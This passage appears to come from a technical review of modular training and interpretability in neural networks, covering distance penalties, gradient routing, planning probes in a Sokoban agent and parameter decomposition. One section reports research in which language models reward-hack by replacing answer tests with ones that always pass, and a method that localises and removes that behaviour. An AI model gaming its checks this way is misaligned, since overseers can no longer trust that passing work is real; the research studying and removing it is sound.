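Even a high alignment score is limited evidence of function. The detection method uses activity correlations, so some agreement with those correlations is built in. Correlation also doesn't show what the neurons contribute. *Clustering Units in Neural Networks* distinguishes grouping neurons by how they respond to inputs from grouping them by how changes in their activity affect outputs, and attribution depends on those effects on outputs.

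### Disabling one direction of movement

Soligo and colleagues tested the effects by changing the weights of trained agents in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds. In one task, an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding balls that move at random. It receives the coordinates of the goal and balls relative to itself, earns a reward of 1 at the goal, and fails if it hits a ball. They also used a three-dimensional version and another task in which the agent has to go to a key. The actor had two hidden layers of 32 neurons each.

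The networks formed a module for each axis of movement. To disable a module, the researchers replaced all its parameters with −50. The table shows what happened to one agent in the three-dimensional task over 10,000 episodes:

| Disabled module | Up/down moves | Left/right moves | Forward/backward moves | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21% | 43% | 36% | 0.77 |
| Forward/backward | 41% | 53% | 6% | 0.40 |
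| Left/right | 23% | 6% | 71% | 0.45 |
| Up/down | 6% | 23% | 71% | 0.53 |

Each intervention sharply reduced movement along one axis, a pattern like the double dissociations that neuropsychologists look for in patients with brain damage. The shares of the different kinds of move must add up to 100%, so when one falls, at least one other must rise, even if the other modules work exactly as before. Reversing the signs of a module's parameters lowered average return to about 0.21, compared with 0.46 when the module was disabled, because the agent made wrong moves along the affected axis instead of avoiding it.

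Soligo and colleagues also conclude that the remaining modules can still make decisions, because the proportion of actions that end in failure does not rise. With the forward/backward module disabled, that proportion fell from 8–10% to 2–3%. But the agent also took many more steps in each episode, and the reported figures imply that about 60% of completed episodes ended in failure, compared with 23% for the intact agent. The remaining modules could still steer along their own axes, but the agent as a whole was much worse at surviving.

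Separation reduces performance somewhat. At the penalty strength where modules emerged, average return fell by 11.4% in the two-dimensional obstacle task, 12.5% in the three-dimensional one and 0.8% in the key task. In the first version of the paper, which used wider networks, it fell by 13.7% when modules began to appear in some training runs and by 20.6% when they appeared consistently.

The penalty strength that caused only a small loss in the key task also separated the modules less completely. In an agent trained with a penalty of about that strength, disabling one module reduced up/down moves from 50% to 5%, but disabling the other reduced left/right moves only from 50% to 28%. In another agent, trained with a penalty six times as strong, disabling each module reduced that module's moves to 3% or less, but the agent's return before any intervention was 0.94 instead of 0.99.

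The lay summary of *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* says that the modular approach also revealed that an agent had learned an incorrect proxy for its task. The agent played Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and its network retained a strong connection from the opponent's position. The opponent follows the ball, so its position is a good guide to the ball's, but an agent that relies on it may fail against an opponent that plays differently. Soligo and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the input and retrained the agent, which then performed only slightly worse.

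This diagnosis is useful, but it doesn't support the case for separate modules, because a Pong paddle moves along one axis and the network formed only one learned module. The flaw became visible because the penalty had removed most of the connections. Some Pong agents achieved a perfect score with 37 parameters, compared with 435 without the penalty. Soligo and colleagues note that Delfosse and colleagues had found the same flaw in 2024 by another method.

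### Choosing where a network learns each behaviour

A distance penalty leaves the engineer to work out afterwards what each learned module does. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, let the engineer assign the jobs beforehand. Suppose part of a network computes the activity a. Gradient routing passes on

m·a + (1 − m)·stop(a),

where stop(a) has the same value as a but blocks the learning signal, and the mask m depends on the training example. The sum always equals a, so the network's output doesn't change. But the mask multiplies the learning signal that reaches the weights behind a. If m = 1, those weights learn as usual, and if m = 0, they learn nothing from that example through this path. An engineer can therefore send the lessons of some examples to one region of the network and keep them out of another.

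Cloud and colleagues tested this on a reinforcement-learning agent in a five-by-five grid, with one square marked with a diamond and another with a ghost. The agent should go to the diamond, but the trainer can observe the outcome of only some episodes. The agent has two sub-networks, called experts, one for the diamond and one for the ghost, and a gate that decides how much weight each expert gets. When the trainer sees which marked square the agent reached, of the two experts, only the one for that square learns from the episode, and the gate learns to activate it. In all other episodes, the whole network learns in the ordinary way. After training, the engineer switches the ghost expert off.

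The agent then went to the diamond more reliably than agents trained by the two alternative methods, and did reasonably well even when the trainer could identify only 1% of the squares. When the trainer could identify 5%, it performed about as well as the others did with six times as much labelling. One alternative discarded the unlabelled episodes and failed to learn. The other rewarded the agent for reaching any square that the trainer did not identify as a ghost. That agent learned to avoid ghosts the trainer could see, but went to nearby ghosts the trainer could not see.

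Here the designer builds two separate modules into the architecture, but they get their roles only during training. Switching one off is a direct intervention, so it supports the claim that the ghost expert caused the agent to seek ghosts. Cloud and colleagues caution that the setting is narrow and that the method works only if the remaining agent still behaves coherently.

The most surprising part of the result is how few labelled episodes were enough. Cloud and colleagues explain this by "absorption", in which labelled examples create features in one region and the network then uses those features on related unlabelled examples. This reduces its errors on those examples, so training does less to form the same features elsewhere. In a language model, they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of the model's internal activity, but after training the words most closely aligned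 with that dimension also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Florida".

A region that absorbs related abilities may also absorb ones the engineer wants to keep. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 words related to virology to one region of a language model with 0.7 billion parameters. Removing the region initially increased the model's error more on general educational text than on virology text. A short period of further training repaired most of the general damage. The increase in error was then larger on virology text (0.18) than on general text (0.03), even after the researchers had retrained the model on two virology examples. The region had therefore taken on much of the virology, but the model had also used it for other text.

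### Gradient routing in larger models

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to reinforcement learning in a language model with 8 billion parameters, compared with the grid-world agent's 273,000. They wanted to remove reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its developers did not intend. They froze the original model and added two sets of neurons to each layer, one to keep and one to remove. When a detector flagged an attempt as a hack, they used it to update only the removable neurons. Otherwise they updated both sets. They also trained the model separately on coding problems that offered no opportunity to hack, using and updating only the set to be kept.

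The model had to solve arithmetic puzzles by writing code, but could cheat by replacing the test of its answer with one that always passed. With both sets of neurons active, it did this in up to 38% of attempts. Removing one set reduced cheating of all kinds to nearly zero. In a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the model without that set solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. Without this routing, when Ward and colleagues trained both sets on every attempt and then removed one, the model still cheated in about 22% of attempts, so the routing had put the behaviour into the removable neurons.

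The model without the removable neurons did not use the kinds of hack that the detector could not recognise more often than it had at the start. Ward and colleagues think the model never learned these hacks in this experiment, because the hack it had already found left it with less to gain from others. The result therefore does not show that the removable neurons contained them. The researchers found only weak evidence of absorption, and in small exploratory experiments the learning signals did not separate strongly between the two sets of neurons.

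They also trained a model with 32 billion parameters on recordings of other models doing coding tasks, half of which contained hacks. They then gave it 99 new tasks with instructions to cheat. It never cheated with routing, but cheated on about 80% of the tasks without it. This supports the method at a larger scale, although they trained only one model per method. Without instructions to cheat, most methods had low rates of hacking, and the advantage of routing was unclear.

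Routing can also put abilities the model needs for its proper task in the neurons that the engineer removes, because attempts that the detector does not flag update both sets of neurons. Ward and colleagues ran six toy tasks with a model of 135 million parameters, leaving out the training that uses only the neurons to be kept. Performance on the intended task fell to almost nothing in two of the six, and below that of the untrained model in a third.

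### Whether training separates roles

These larger experiments weaken the objection that gradient routing works only in tiny networks. It is still a strong objection to distance penalties in agents, because Soligo and colleagues' evidence comes from actors with 64 hidden neurons in total. They call their work a proof of concept and expect modules to be less independent in more complex architectures.

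A more basic problem is that all of these methods divided agents by behaviour instead of by role. Suppose a MiniGrid agent steps left into a ball. Disabling the left/right module would show that it drives left/right movement, but not whether it misjudged where the ball would go or gave too little weight to the danger. Predicting the ball's path and weighing the danger are different roles, and the module may mix them together. The ghost expert has the same problem, because it handles everything involved in reaching a ghost.

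Using different labels would not easily fix this in gradient routing as Cloud and colleagues use it, because the masks depend on the training example, and an agent can learn from a single episode both what an action leads to and how good the result is. A mask could instead depend on the training objective. The shared transformer described earlier, which only the actor could update, in effect had such a mask, but both modules still used its weights.

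The training data may also determine whether two roles can separate. *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* argues that a network represents two quantities in separate neurons if the combinations of their values in the data are spread out enough. The paper uses this to explain why recordings from the entorhinal cortex, a brain region involved in navigation, show separate signals for place and reward in some experiments and mixed ones in others. If the theory carries over to artificial agents, one that always finds its reward in the same corner may not learn to represent place and value separately. Varying the reward's location might then separate them more effectively than a stronger penalty.

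Modular training may still help with circuit discovery, the search for the connections in a trained network that carry out a particular task. Earlier researchers studying networks that add numbers and keep the remainder had to process the networks' internal activity mathematically to see that they arrange numbers in a circle. After brain-inspired modular training, Liu and colleagues could see circles in the activity of individual neurons, though they already knew what to look for and the network was small. Soligo and colleagues suggest that a mild distance penalty might make larger agents easier to analyse after training without forcing them to divide completely into modules, but they leave this to future work.

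## The case for finding roles inside an undivided agent

Distance penalties and gradient routing change how an agent learns, and sometimes make it worse at its task. Other researchers leave training alone and look for roles in the finished network. If this works, nobody has to decide in advance how to divide the agent or accept worse performance, and engineers can use the method on agents that already exist. They can also test the roles they find by intervening on the network, much as they would test a module that was built in.

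The most detailed evidence concerns planning. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a model-free agent, one whose designers gave it no world model. They found what they call the first mechanistic evidence that such an agent can learn to plan.

### A puzzle and an agent without a planning module

The agent plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid with walls. It cannot pull boxes, so a single push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, which is why a good player has to look ahead.

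Guez and colleagues introduced the agent's design in 2019. An encoder processes the board and feeds a stack of three recurrent layers, which keep a memory from one moment to the next. The stack runs three times before each move, and each layer's memory holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. One output head then scores the possible moves, and another estimates value. The designers separated acting from valuing only in these final heads and included no separate component for prediction or planning. After 250 million steps of training, the agent solved 97.3% of levels it had not seen before.

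Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Earlier researchers had found that this kind of agent solves more levels if it has to stand still for the first few steps, which gives the network extra computing time. But an agent that relies on learned rules of thumb might also benefit from extra time, so Bush and colleagues examined the network's internal workings.

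### Reading the plan with probes

The researchers guessed that the agent would plan square by square, using two concepts. For each square, the agent's approach direction records the direction from which the agent will next step onto that square, and the box-push direction records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off that square. Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The correct value depends on what the agent goes on to do, so the researchers could label a square only after the episode had ended.

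For each layer and concept, they trained a linear probe. If g is the list of 32 numbers that the layer holds for a square, the probe gives each value k the score

l_k = w_k · g,

where w_k is a list of 32 learned weights, and predicts the value with the highest score. With five values, the probe has only 160 weights, which leaves it little room to work out a plan by itself. As a further check, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw board instead of the agent's memory.

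The F1 score measures a probe's success by combining the share of its predictions that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect probe scores 1. In the second layer, probes for the box-push direction scored 0.91 to 0.93 on each of the four directions, while the baseline scored 0.31 on "right" and 0 on the other three. Probes for the approach direction scored about 0.82.

The baseline was at a disadvantage because it received only the contents of one square, while the agent's memory of that square can contain information from all over the board. When Bush and colleagues let both probes use a block of nine squares, the baseline rose to between 0.40 and 0.42 on box pushes, and the probes of the agent's memory rose to about 0.93. Enlarging the block further also helped the baseline more than the probes of the agent's memory. The agent therefore seems to store each part of the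 plan at the matching square.

Probes can also fail, which makes their successes more informative. Bush and colleagues tested whether the agent stores its plan as an ordered list, with one entry for each upcoming action. Probes for these entries received a layer's entire memory and had 64 times as many weights, but they did only slightly better than a baseline. The researchers conclude that the agent does not plan in this way, though the result excludes only a list that a linear probe can read.

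Probing is limited because researchers have to guess both the concept and how the network stores it. Bush and colleagues assumed that the agent represents its concepts linearly and square by square, and they warn that the second assumption probably fails for some agents, such as simulated robots controlled by networks without a grid-like layout. If a probe fails, either guess may be wrong, and even a successful probe does not show that the network uses the information, as with the image models that counted objects.

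### How plans form and change

The researchers decoded the stored directions for the whole board at successive moments to see whether they behaved like a plan. The decoded pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Some routes grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target until they met, and several could grow at once. Computer scientists call searching from both ends bidirectional search, whereas MuZero's tree search only works forwards.

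The agent also changed routes that could not work. In one level, the decoded plan first sent a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. A few rounds of computation later, the plan sent the box on a longer route around the corridor. In other levels, the plan sent two boxes to the same target and then reassigned one of them. When the researchers added a wall across a planned route partway through an episode, the agent formed a new route. Removing a wall to open a shortcut changed the plan in some levels but not in others.

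Bush and colleagues chose or built these examples, so they show what the agent can do but not how often it does it. A more systematic test used corridors of different lengths, with one box and target at the mouth and another box and target at the far end. Pushing the nearest box onto its target seals the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. If a route grows backwards from the far end, the agent should need more computing time to avoid this mistake in a longer corridor, and it did. The agent solved at least half of the levels with a corridor of length 2 without any extra time, but for length 14 it had to stand still for three steps first to solve that many.

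The decoded plans also improved with extra time. When the agent stood still for five steps, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation, the probes predicted its later behaviour with steadily increasing accuracy. Bush and colleagues also examined copies of the agent saved during the first fifth of training, and found that copies that represented the two concepts more clearly gained more from standing still. On its own, this correlation is weak evidence that the agent uses the concepts to plan, because many abilities improve together early in training.

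### Steering the agent

Stronger evidence comes from interventions. A probe's weights w_k for a value k, such as "right", also define a direction in the agent's memory. Bush and colleagues changed the memory of a square from g to g + w_k, which should make the agent represent that square as having value k.

The researchers built levels with a short route and a long one, in which the agent normally takes the short one. In half of the levels the agent chose between two paths for itself, and in the other half between two routes for a box. They added the vector for "never" to every square of the short route, and the vector for a direction to the first square of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they added random vectors of similar size.

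| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, vectors from probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random vectors | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, vectors from probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random vectors | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

Random vectors also worked quite often, so disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way. Their success varied greatly between sets. The clearest result is for box routes in the third layer, where the probes' vectors succeeded about twenty times as often as random ones.

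The researchers marked only the first square of the long route, and the agent completed the rest by itself. Plans decoded from the altered runs also showed the long route. The intervention therefore seems to have changed the agent's moves by changing its plan.

The vectors could also replace extra computing time. In a further set of 200 corridor levels, the agent solved none when it moved immediately, but most when it first stood still and had time to compute. Bush and colleagues added a vector that marked the agent as stepping into the corridor. The agent could then solve levels without the extra time, although the vector did not specify where to push the box. A signal about the agent's own path had changed what it did with the box, as one would expect if the network checks its plan for the agent's path against its plan for the box.

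The effect depended on the layer. In the second layer, marking the agent's path worked well, but marking the box's route worked no better than a random vector. In the third layer, marking the box's route worked much better than marking the agent's path. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between plans either in the second layer or between the second and third layers. If so, they have found a role that no designer assigned.

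The paper reports similar signs of planning in versions of the agent with one layer and with nine, and preliminary signs in a different type of network and in an agent playing a small version of Pac-Man. It leaves open whether a typical agent in a typical environment can learn to plan.

### Reading the plan from the weights

Probes show where information is in a network but not how the network produces it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traces much of the planning process in the weights of a separately trained network of the same design.

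Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is like a map of the board with one number per square. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels in the three layers and found that 59, which they call path channels, hold parts of the agent's plan. For example, strong activity at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from that square. They could not interpret 21 of the other channels.

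To test this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had stored from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Because the groups differ in size, they also erased 37 randomly chosen path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

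Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to change the agent's next action. Edits to the box channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. For channels that record the agent's own path, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore help researchers find a role without isolating the signals that carry it out.

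The channels made the weights easier to read. The network applies small grids of weights, called kernels, at every square. Some kernels copy activity in the "box right" channel one square to the right, which extends a route in the direction a push would move the box. Others extend routes backwards from targets or around corners. Walls put negative values into the path channels, and the same kernels carry these values back along a route until the route disappears and another can replace it. When two routes compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

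In one large level, reversing the negative values at a group of wall squares made the network stop backtracking and plan a route straight through the wall. In another test, multiplying the weights of the extending kernels by 1.4 let the agent solve a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 boards. Both results support the account of how the network extends and abandons routes.

The researchers analysed one trained network in detail and found the main mechanisms in four others. They could interpret the network's weights because its channels happened to match directions on the board. Some researchers try to decompose weights without relying on such a match.

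### Forecast, intention or value

This is strong evidence that planning is localised in the network and affects behaviour. It is much less clear that anyone has separated the roles that make up planning.

The box-push direction is both a forecast of where a box will go and a statement of what the agent will do. In Sokoban, the two always match, because a box moves right if the agent pushes it right and nothing blocks it. If an engineer adds the vector for "right" to a box's square, the network may forecast that the box will move right and choose moves that fit the forecast, or it may adopt the goal of pushing the box right. In either case, the agent walks to the left of the box and pushes, so a success rate of 80.6% supports both interpretations equally. "Never" is even more ambiguous, because it could mean that a push is impossible, that the agent has ruled it out, or that it would be a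 bad move.

The box-push concept covers only the push that will happen, whereas a world model also covers actions the agent will not take. Which push happens depends on both the rules of the game and the agent's choices, so a probe for the concept is trained to detect a mixture of prediction and policy.

Some observations suggest that the network searches for ways to solve a level rather than forecasting what will happen. Bush and colleagues showed the agent levels in which it was not on the board, so no box could ever move. The network still formed routes from boxes to targets. These routes were false as forecasts, but they make sense as products of a search. This interpretation is not certain, because the network might make bad forecasts in a situation so unlike its training.

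A better test would use boards on which forecast and intention differ. For example, a board could have a slippery square where pushing the box right always sends it down. If the signal followed the agent's push, it would represent an intention, and if it followed the box's movement, it would represent a forecast. But the agent would first have to learn this rule, and training on slippery boards might lead it to develop two separate signals. The test could then succeed without showing that the original agent represented forecast and intention separately.

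The kernels seem closer to a world model, because they encode where a push would take a box, whichever push the agent chooses. Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. But the kernels that continue a route straight ahead have larger weights than those that turn a corner, which makes the agent prefer straight routes. So the same weights encode both the effect of a push and a preference among pushes.

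Taufeeque and colleagues also think activity in the path channels resembles a value function. Targets add positive activity, obstacles add negative activity, and the network chooses the route with more activity. The resemblance is incomplete, because each step reduces the agent's reward but activity does not fall as a route gets longer. The network tends to choose shorter routes only because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They suggest that the critic, which does have its own output head, simply counts the active squares in the path channels.

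If this interpretation is right, the network can use one number to help predict where a box will go, value the push and select it. This is module conflation in a mechanism that researchers understand unusually well. Suppose the agent is about to push a box into a dead end. An engineer could find the faulty route in the path channels before the agent carried it out, and check whether a wall had produced a negative value. This would help diagnose the fault, but if the negative value was present and too weak, the engineer could not tell whether the network had underestimated the obstacle or undervalued avoiding it, because nothing in the channel distinguishes the two.

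### World models recovered from behaviour

Some undivided agents must contain predictive information, which is another reason to look inside them. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that an observer can recover a world model from the behaviour of any agent competent at a wide enough range of goals, whatever its architecture.

The proof assumes an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state fully, the rules never change, and it is possible to get from every state to every other. The agent takes a goal as input and always responds to the same goal and history with the same action. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching a place and then taking a certain action, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent must satisfy

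P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds),

where δ is its maximum failure rate. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another. The observer can then obtain an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For a transition with a probability of 0.8 and an agent that always does as well as the best possible one, the limit is about 0.18 if n = 11 and 0.06 if n = 101. If the failure rate is 0.5 and n = 101, the limit is 0.08. An agent that often fails can therefore still reveal an accurate model if it is competent at long enough sequences of subgoals.

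The recovery procedure gives the agent a series of either-or goals and records which alternative it pursues. To estimate how often pulling a lever opens a door, an observer asks the agent to pull it ten times, with the goal of the door opening either more than r times or at most r times. Each alternative requires a different first action, so that action reveals the agent's choice. If the true chance is 0.8, the door has a 0.68 probability of opening more than 7 times but only a 0.38 probability of opening more than 8 times. The best agent therefore chooses "more than r" up to r = 7 and "at most r" from r = 8. The switch at 8 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.8. An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point when the two alternatives are almost equally likely, which is one source of error.

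Richens and colleagues also show that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, because such an agent can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they trained agents that failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and improved as the agents became able to handle longer goals.

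Later papers revisit the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) allows policies that choose actions at random. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that general agents perform better at some tasks than others, and examines what an observer can recover about a single transition from goals built around it.

Agent 3 in the gambling example stored only the product of a chance and a worth, which was enough because it faced one fixed choice. The theorem shows why an agent with many goals is different. Each goal changes what the outcomes are worth while the chances stay the same, so an agent that must respond well to many goals cannot rely on a single product. Its behaviour across goals therefore has to contain information about the chances.

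But the agent need not store this information in a separate part. In principle, someone could use a world model to calculate the best action for every goal and history, write the actions in an enormous table and delete the model. An agent that followed the table would satisfy the theorem, and an observer could recover the transition probabilities from it, but no entry in the table would be a prediction. An engineer can change the choices of agent 1 in the gambling example by correcting a probability in one place, but could not do this with the table. Richens and colleagues say that the theorem proves that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it for planning or any other specific purpose.

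The recovered model also describes the real environment, which may differ from what the agent predicts. To recover the agent's own predictions, Richens and colleagues have to assume instead that it acts almost optimally according to some internal model. That is a strong assumption about an agent that has just failed, because it may have predicted accurately but planned badly.

The theorem also does not cover the Sokoban agent, which does not take varying goals as a separate input. Sokoban also breaks the assumption that every state is reachable from every other, because the agent cannot move a box back out of a corner. Evidence that the agent uses predictions therefore has to come from its internal activity.

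Researchers often conclude that a network has a world model because, after they edit its representation of the world, it acts sensibly for the edited world. Richens and colleagues also warn that this reasoning risks being circular, since expecting an agent to adapt sensibly to such edits amounts to assuming that it already has a causal world model. Their objection has some force against the claim that the Sokoban agent contains a world model, but less against the claim that the decoded routes cause its moves, because Bush and colleagues measured that effect and compared it with the effect of random edits.

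## The case for dividing the weights instead of the architecture

Most networks are harder to interpret than the Sokoban agent's, whose channels happened to match directions on the board. A neuron may take part in several unrelated computations, and a single computation may use neurons in several layers. Dividing such a network into neurons or layers gives parts that are easy to remove but may not match anything the network does.

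Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, propose looking for mechanisms in a network's weights. They concede that a neuron-by-neuron description of the network is perfectly accurate, but object that it is needlessly long and consists of polysemantic pieces. Their example is a language model that uses a single mechanism to store the fact that the sky is blue. The weights involved may belong to many neurons in several layers, but together they form one pattern across all the network's weights. Changing the weights along that pattern changes the output when the model uses the fact, but an engineer could set the pattern to zero without any effect while the model is doing something else.

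Most interpretability research starts from a network's activity rather than its weights. Goodfire, which developed the latest version of the method, argues that reading this activity does not immediately explain the computations that produced it.

### A matrix with two jobs

Consider a layer with two input neurons and two output neurons, whose weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). Suppose it only receives the inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1). The first gives (1 + 1, 1 − 1) = (2, 0) and the second gives (0, 2), so the layer has two jobs, one for each input.

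Both jobs use both input neurons. If an engineer silences the first input neuron when the input is (1, 1), the layer receives (0, 1) and produces (1, −1). The ablation shows that the neuron matters, but it spoils both outputs, including the second, which should have stayed at 0.

The engineer could instead split the matrix into two matrices that add up to it:

| Part | Rows | Reads | Writes | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
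|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) and (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0) and (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |

Each part is a rank-one matrix, which outputs one fixed vector scaled by how strongly the input points in one direction. Removing part B leaves the response to (1, 1) at (2, 0) but reduces the response to (1, −1) to zero.

In this matrix, silencing the second output neuron would work just as well, but only because each part happens to write to a single output neuron. A matrix with the rows (3, −1) and (1, 3) turns (1, 1) into (2, 4) and (1, −1) into (4, −2). Both jobs then use every input and output neuron, but the same two reading directions still separate them.

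*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. The output of a divided matrix for an input x is

y = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c,

where v_c is the direction that part c reads, u_c is the vector it writes, and g_c is positive if the part matters for this input and 0 if it does not. For the input (1, 1), part A has g = 1 and part B has g = 0, so y = 1 × 2 × (1, 0) = (2, 0). In a real network, nobody knows the directions or the values of g in advance, and the methods differ mainly in how they find them.

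### From attributions to random ablations

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, trains a set of components to add up to the network's weights. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributed, using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the weights. It then runs the network with only the top few components and trains those few to reproduce the original output. It also penalises components that involve many layers or many directions.

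The method recovered the known mechanisms of all three toy networks it was tested on, with small errors. One network stored more features than it had dimensions, another computed more functions than it had neurons, and the third spread each function over several layers.

The method was hard to apply to larger networks. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to choose in advance how many components an input should use. Gradients can also give a wrong estimate of the effect of removing a component.

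Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, address all three problems. They divide each weight matrix into rank-one parts, which they call subcomponents, and replace the gradient estimates with ablations. Small helper networks predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

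where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g = 1, then m = 1 and the subcomponent stays intact. If g = 0, then m can take any value from 0 to 1, so training may remove the subcomponent wholly, partly or not at all. The output should stay the same in every case. For the input (1, 1) in the two-job matrix, part B contributes (0, 0) at full strength and at any fraction of it, so it passes.

A helper network could satisfy this requirement by marking everything as important, so training also penalises high values of g. The stochastic method recovered the known mechanisms in all the earlier toy networks and in two harder ones where the attribution-based method had failed in practice.

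In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted parameter decomposition to transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They recovered the expected two-step mechanism in a toy model that continues repeated patterns, and found subcomponents for concepts such as "golf" and "basketball" in GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model.

### Ablations chosen to do damage

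Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found that random ablations were too lenient for language models. A random sample rarely includes the worst combination. Without further training against such combinations, they could find sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal made the model's predictions worse than random ones. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, therefore also searches for the most damaging ablations and trains against them. It has four requirements:

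| Requirement | Meaning | How training encourages it |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful to the parameters | The subcomponents add up to the original weights | A penalty on the squared difference, with a leftover matrix to supply the rest |
| Minimal | Each input needs as few subcomponents as possible | A penalty on causal importance |
| Mechanistically faithful | Any set that includes the important subcomponents reproduces the output | Penalties on changes in output under random and adversarial ablations |
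| Simple | Each subcomponent does as little as possible | The rank-one form and an extra penalty on frequent use |

The third requirement is much stricter than requiring the network to work when all unimportant subcomponents are removed. Suppose someone adds two parts to the two-job matrix, one that turns (1, 1) into (0, 5) and another that turns it into (0, −5). These cancel, so the parts still sum to the original matrix. Removing both leaves (2, 0), so they look unimportant, but testing every combination would show that removing only the first gives (2, −5).

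Without this requirement, a decomposition could even have a separate part for every training example. Each part would reproduce the correct output on its own example, but together they would explain nothing about how the network works. Such parts fail once training switches some of them on for other examples.

Nobody can test every combination, so an optimiser adjusts the values of r to change the output as much as possible. Training minimises

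½ × adversarial change + ½ × random change + λ₁ × importance + λ₂ × frequency + λ₃ × weight difference,

where the λs set the strength of the last three penalties. The first two terms measure how far the model's predicted probabilities move, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical. The importance term adds up g^p over all the subcomponents and averages over positions in the text. During training, p falls from 2 to 0.4. An importance of 0.01 then costs about 0.16 instead of 0.0001, which pushes small values towards zero.

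The frequency term is needed because one rank-one matrix can still combine unrelated jobs. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to do one thing when its reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. If a subcomponent is fully important at s positions in a batch of text, its frequency penalty is proportional to s × log₂(1 + s). Ignoring the constant factor, one subcomponent used at four positions has a penalty of 4 × log₂ 5 ≈ 9.3, while two used at two positions each have a combined penalty of 2 × 2 × log₂ 3 ≈ 6.3. The importance term alone would be the same for both arrangements, so it would not favour splitting the jobs.

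An unrestricted adversary would be too strict, however. Suppose that 100 unused subcomponents each add a tiny disturbance to the output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. The disturbances cancel, but an adversary that removed only the negative ones would leave a total of 0.5. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want to call all 100 important for this reason. So when they evaluate a decomposition, they require the adversary to use the same ablations for a whole batch of texts, which makes it harder to exploit coincidences in any one text.

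### Dividing a language model

They applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the table that converts tokens (words and word fragments) to and from internal activity. They divided the model's 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents. After training, only 9,972 had an average causal importance above one in a million, and the model needed an average of 205 of these, about 2%, at each position in a text.

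Dividing the weights lost some of the model's ability. The prediction error was 2.71 for the original model, 2.72 with all the subcomponents active, and 2.94 with only the important ones. The original model had reached an error of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the selected subcomponents miss much of what it learned later.

The division held up much less well when the adversarial test ran for longer. After 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40.2, so removing certain combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents drastically changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not expect complete robustness, for the reason given above, but they think a much more robust division is possible. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

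### Computations that span attention heads

Attention provides the clearest case against architectural units. In a transformer, attention copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. Queries and keys determine which tokens it copies from, and values determine what it copies. Designers divide each attention layer into heads, which do this in parallel, and researchers often treat one head as one mechanism.

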